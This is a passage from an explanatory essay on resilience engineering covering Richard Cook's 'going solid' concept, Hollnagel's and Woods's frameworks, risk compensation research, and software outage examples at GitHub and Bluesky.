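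Brooker found this hard to reconcile with the large improvements in traffic safety since then, and noted that skiers do not seem to take significantly more risks when they wear helmets. The systematic review *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* covered 23 studies, of which 18 found no support for the idea that helmet use is associated with riskier behaviour, three had mixed results, and two supported it.

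People do compensate in some settings, though. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, a study of the Covid-19 pandemic, found the effect in its title but judged the compensation to be partial at best. A 2006 review of road safety research by the Belgian research centre Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid concluded that road users sometimes change their behaviour in ways that offset the intended effect of a safety measure, and that this could affect accident risk as well as how people drove. The literature review in *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* also found mixed results, including a study in which helmets led men, but not women, to cycle faster.

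People therefore seem to offset some of their added safety by taking more risks, but usually not all of it, so a wider margin still leaves them safer than before. But the studies of helmets and masks are about individuals, so they cannot settle how organisations, which Cook was talking about, respond to a wider margin. Organisations could well offset more of the added safety, because a hospital can earn money from every extra patient it fits in, whereas a cyclist gains little by riding more dangerously in a helmet.

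## How do operators keep a system from failing?

Cook argues that accidents are rare because people notice where the operating point is heading and bring it back, even as cost and workload keep pushing systems towards an accident and organisations keep relaxing their safety margins. According to Fishman, Cook said in New York that humans "monitor, alert, anticipate and learn", and that these four activities create resilience. In his slides for the 2015 air traffic control conference, Cook defines resilience as the capacity to respond to a disturbance, protect the most important goals and return to normal running.

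### The four activities

Cook's list is close to one by Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher and a founder of resilience engineering, the study of how organisations cope with the unexpected. Hollnagel (2010) says in *How Resilient Is Your Organisation?* that a resilient organisation can respond, monitor, anticipate and learn. Fishman has "alert" where Hollnagel has "respond". Cook may have changed the word or Fishman may have misheard it, but "respond" fits better because an alert doesn't move the operating point until somebody acts on it. Cook also used the word in 2012, when High Scalability recorded his list as monitoring, responding, adapting and learning.

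John Allspaw illustrated Hollnagel's four abilities on Kitchen Soap, partly with examples from Etsy. The ability to monitor includes graphs and alarms, but Allspaw also wanted teams to monitor themselves, for instance by asking whether months without an outage had made them complacent. Hollnagel adds that monitoring needs leading indicators, which change before a problem occurs. A website team could watch for a disk filling up, rather than rely only on lagging indicators such as last month's number of outages.

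Responding starts when an alarm goes off and the on-call engineer has to work out what is wrong. Hollnagel points out that the engineer must also recognise that the problem is serious enough to act on, and have the resources to act. Allspaw cites the psychologist Dietrich Dörner, who found that people tend to focus on the current state of things and neglect how fast it is changing. If 1% of a site's requests are failing and the share doubles every five minutes, 64% will be failing half an hour later.

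To anticipate problems before a public change to its site, Etsy held meetings where people from engineering, product and customer support named ways the change could go wrong and planned what to do. Its engineers also ran "GameDay" exercises, in which they deliberately broke parts of the live site. Hollnagel takes anticipation to mean looking further ahead, including to new laws and changes in what customers want. He thinks very few organisations put serious effort into it.

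Teams usually learn from an outage in a post-mortem afterward, but Allspaw valued near misses too. Etsy engineers who had almost brought the site down sometimes emailed the whole team to explain how. Allspaw also thought teams should study their successes, because if 9 out of 100 software releases cause outages, the other 91 may show what people are doing right.

Hollnagel goes further and argues that a resilient organisation is necessarily safe, because more things going right means fewer going wrong. This follows only if the amount of work stays the same. Suppose a hospital has 10 serious failures in 10,000 operations, improves, and then performs 20,000 operations with 15 failures. More operations now go right, but more also go wrong. Hirschhorn's law, that people stretch a system as soon as it improves, suggests this will happen often.

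David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University who worked with Cook for many years, gives a similar list but leaves out monitoring and adds synchronising (Woods, 2018). Synchronising means adjusting how people in different roles coordinate so that they keep up with events and don't work at cross purposes. This matters most when one group's problem quickly spreads to all the others, as in a full hospital.

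### Going solid

Cook and Rasmussen described this sudden change in their 2005 paper and called it "going solid". Cook returned to it in slides from 2015, but Fishman does not mention it in the account of the New York talk.

The name is slang from nuclear power. A steam boiler normally contains both water and steam. Steam compresses easily, so it absorbs small changes in pressure. If the boiler fills completely with water, it loses this cushion and abruptly becomes dangerous and hard to control.

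A hospital uses its spare capacity as a cushion. Its units are usually loosely coupled, meaning a change in one has little effect on the others. If intensive care is full, staff can keep a new patient in the emergency department or the recovery room for a while. Once every unit is full, the units become tightly coupled, and a minor event in one can determine what happens in the others.

Cook and Rasmussen give an example from a large American hospital. A team was finishing a routine operation on patient A, who could not leave the operating room because the recovery room was full. Patient B should have gone straight to intensive care but was in the recovery room because patient C had the intensive care bed. Patient C was well enough for an ordinary ward, but patient D was in the ward bed. Patient D was ready to go home and was waiting for a relative to collect him.

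The hospital stayed solid for about five weeks. Staff timed operations to end when they expected other patients to leave. Senior managers began deciding on individual beds and transfers, and the hospital created a nursing post to manage beds centrally. Cook and Rasmussen say managers' demands for information in such periods add to the pressure on staff, who must also decide which patients can safely leave early.

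Some staff protect their own unit by exaggerating how sick its patients are, which brings in more nurses. Others keep a patient who is ready for the ward in an intensive care bed until they need the bed for somebody else. These tricks help the unit but keep the hospital full.

On Rasmussen's diagram, going solid means that the operating point suddenly makes much larger movements. Suppose, using invented numbers, that these movements follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) around the point's average position. The chance that a single movement crosses the accident boundary depends on the average distance from the boundary and on the standard deviation, which measures the typical size of the movements:

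| Average distance from the boundary | Standard deviation 0.5 | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 740 | 1 in 15 |
| 2 units | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 6 |

At 3 units, increasing the standard deviation from 0.5 to 2 raises the chance from about one in a billion to one in 15, although the average position is the same and nobody has lowered a standard. A bell curve makes extreme movements very rare, and real movements may not follow one, so the figure of one in a billion is the least realistic.

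The lower row could represent an organisation that has let its safety margin creep outwards. Cook (2015), in *Going solid & flirting with the margin*, slides for the heads of air traffic organisations, says that an organisation might manage either problem alone, but that the combination is a threat and will be hard to see in incident reports. In the table, moving one unit closer raises the chance to 1 in 32,000, doubling the size of the movements raises it to 1 in 740, and doing both raises it to 1 in 44.

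Cook and Rasmussen warned that information technology could make this worse. Hospitals were buying it because they believed it would push the accident boundary further away, but it connects units that used to work separately and can take away room to improvise. Cook and Rasmussen say some barcode systems for checking medication had done the latter.

### How operators make room

In the same slides, Cook says that operators produce safety by decoupling the system as the operating point nears the margin. In the hospital, a lounge where patient D could wait for his relative would have freed the ward bed and broken the chain. Cook's example from air traffic control is splitting a sector, or dividing a busy block of airspace so that one controller doesn't have to handle all of it.

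Cook lists other tactics in both sets of 2015 slides. Operators move people and equipment to where demand is rising, and reorganise tasks while the work is under way. They also deliberately give up lesser goals. Air traffic controllers briefly delay departures during a rush, which leaves them able to respond if something else happens. Cook considers it a mark of expertise to make such sacrifices smoothly, giving up more only as the situation demands. Web engineers make a similar sacrifice when they switch off an online shop's product recommendations to keep its checkout working.

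These tactics are plausible, but Cook's slides do not measure their effect, and he notes there that he is not an air traffic control expert. Two hospital studies from 2026 give some idea of the benefits and drawbacks of moving resources.

*Evaluating the Resilience of ICU Nurse Staffing Standard Operating Procedures* compared three staffing rules in a simulation based on 48,495 real intensive care stays. With a rule that increased staffing as demand rose, the simulated unit had 4.26 adverse events per 100 patient-days, 16.8% fewer than the 5.12 under a fixed nurse-to-patient ratio. A rule that adjusted staffing to how sick the patients were did slightly worse than the fixed ratio, at 5.22, so not every kind of flexibility helped. A rule that adds nurses when a unit is busy may also use more nursing hours overall, so a fair test of flexibility would hold total hours constant.

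Sharing beds has clearer drawbacks. *Barriers, Facilitators, and Strategies for Sustaining the Hospital-Wide "One Bed" Model*, a study of staff views at a Chinese hospital that shares beds between specialties, also reviews research from elsewhere. Patients on another specialty's ward tend to stay longer and are more likely to return to hospital within 30 days, though they may differ from other patients in ways that explain this. Modelling studies suggest that sharing only some of the beds could keep much of the benefit. Full sharing relieves one crowded unit, but it also couples the wards. A surge in one specialty can then fill beds everywhere and contribute to the whole hospital going solid.

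Even if the tactics work, they may not be the main reason that accidents are rare. Cook's slides describe air traffic control as "highly resilient rather than highly reliable", but commercial flying is also safe because engines and other components seldom fail. Controllers have time to deal with unusual problems partly because there are so few. To show how much the operators contribute, researchers would have to compare similar units that have similar equipment but give their staff different amounts of freedom.

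### Should operators help to steer?

Brooker proposed using operators' knowledge to choose where a system runs. Organisations usually become more cautious after an accident, but they get no such feedback between accidents. Investigations are also difficult, and one that ends with "human error" will probably not show which way to move the operating point. Brooker therefore wanted feedback from the sharp end to act as a third gradient, alongside cost and effort, that would constantly push the operating point away from danger.

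For example, engineers who had dealt with several near misses in a week might be able to postpone the next release. The counter-gradients in Cook's slides all fade, but this one could last as long as people kept it up.

Brooker says the proposal needs constant attention from operators and a conscious choice by the organisation to include them in deciding how to run the system. That choice is probably harder. A manager who postpones a release accepts a definite loss to prevent an accident that might never have happened, and has to keep doing so through long periods when nothing goes wrong.

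Brooker may also expect too much when he says this feedback would measure the local position of the safety boundary. Operators do not know exactly where the boundary is either, and they have their own reasons to prefer easier ways of working. But they know about workarounds and near misses that managers never hear of. The simulated shipping companies had fewer accidents when managers could see all the crew's shortcuts, which supports asking operators even if their answers are imprecise.

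Earlier warnings do not guarantee better results, though. Krasnovsky, who designed a monitor to help software engineers decide when to pause a series of changes, cites a related experiment, DriftGuard-SLA. In that experiment, earlier interventions came with only an inconclusive reduction in how long violations lasted.

### When operators run out of capacity

Brooker's plan and Cook's explanation both rely on operators having time and attention to spare. In Surfing Complexity, the software engineer Lorin Hochstein compares Rasmussen's boundary with a different one in Woods's work, which helps explain what happens when operators lack that spare capacity.

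Rasmussen's diagram has one boundary for accidents. Woods instead describes an envelope, the range of conditions a system can handle. The idea resembles an aircraft's flight envelope, the range of speeds and altitudes at which it can fly safely. The envelope has several edges, and crossing any of them can cause an accident. In Hochstein's reading, pressure to work faster and more cheaply makes the system brittle near an edge, so its performance collapses suddenly.

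In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, Woods (2016) attributes the collapse to people using up their capacity as they respond. Each problem they are handling leaves less time, staff and equipment for the next one. When nothing is left, the system is saturated, and it may fail at the next disturbance. Woods calls the opposite of brittleness graceful extensibility, the ability of a system to stretch when events go beyond what it normally handles. An emergency department does this when it finds extra resources and changes its priorities after a disaster with many casualties.

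Saturation can look sudden because the same increase in demand adds more to the backlog as a system nears capacity. Suppose problems arrive at random and one engineer can fix an average of 10 an hour, one at a time. Under the usual assumptions of queueing theory, the engineer will have an average of 4 unresolved problems if 8 arrive each hour, 9 if 9 arrive, and 19 if 9.5 arrive. At 10 or more an hour, the backlog keeps growing.

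Rasmussen's diagram doesn't represent this well. The workload and accident boundaries are on opposite sides, so a system that is exhausting its staff can look far from an accident. But if the staff keep accidents rare, exhausting them could cause one. Woods's version represents this better because it treats the ability to respond as something that can run out.

*From cognitive overload to institutional escalation* (2026) proposes that overload can also be hard to see from outside, because clinicians may still be compensating when the demands on them exceed their mental capacity. Nobody has yet tested this hypothesis, but it matches Allspaw's advice that teams should check whether their ability to respond is getting worse.

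*Life comes at you fast* (2026), a post on Hochstein's blog Surfing Complexity, describes a similar risk at GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. AI tools had sharply increased the load on the site, and Hochstein thought it was running "too close to the margin". Engineers needed time to rebuild parts of the system, but outages kept interrupting that work, and the delays made further outages more likely.

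Hochstein also examined an April 2026 outage at the social network Bluesky that clearly shows both the coupling and the improvisation. A new internal service made fewer than three requests a second, but some were for 15,000 to 20,000 items at once. The receiving program opened a separate connection for each item and ran out of ports, the numbered channels that a computer assigns to connections. Each port also stayed unavailable for about a minute after its connection closed. The resulting errors led to a series of further problems, until the program ran out of memory and crashed.

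The engineers worked around the problem by spreading the connections over additional local addresses, each with its own set of ports. In Woods's terms, they extended the envelope instead of retreating from its edge. They could do so because somebody knew that the computer limits combinations of address and port, not ports alone. Cook had this kind of detail in mind in 2012 when he objected to hiding the workings of components from operators.

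### "Productivity eats resilience for lunch"

Cook used this phrase in his October 2015 slides to warn the air traffic control conference that its industry was using up the capacity that kept it safe. He compared productivity to Pac-Man, eating resilience until it runs into an accident. He thought the industry would find it hard to notice the loss because accidents were so rare.

Operators can unintentionally contribute to this by doing their jobs well. If a shift with two spare controllers has no incidents, the spare controllers may seem unnecessary. Woods similarly says that people elsewhere in an organisation can miss the need for such resources and inadvertently cut them to meet production targets. These cuts also save money. Cook and Rasmussen note that a hospital's finances may improve when it goes solid, because it spreads its fixed costs over more patients. The five weeks that frightened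 the nurses could therefore look good in the accounts.

Cook told the conference that "there will be more accidents", but the slides give no date or rate, so almost any later accident would fit the prediction. Tracking the number of spare controllers and how long controllers take to recover from a storm would be more informative. If spare controllers became fewer and recovery slower for years, Cook would be right that productivity was using up resilience, even if accidents stayed rare.

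Cook did not claim to know how to prevent failure. Both sets of 2015 slides end their list of ideas with "But how?", which he calls "the big research question in safety". He suggested studying ordinary work (including methods of decoupling, such as splitting sectors), looking at how people recover from problems, and giving operators better tools for seeing what is coming.

Hochstein wrote in 2026 that he knew of no technology company whose reliability staff study what people do when nothing appears to be happening. Even engineers who follow Cook's and Hollnagel's ideas mostly study incidents. Hochstein suspects that interviews would be the best place to start, because most software engineers work alone at a computer, where an observer can see little of what they do.
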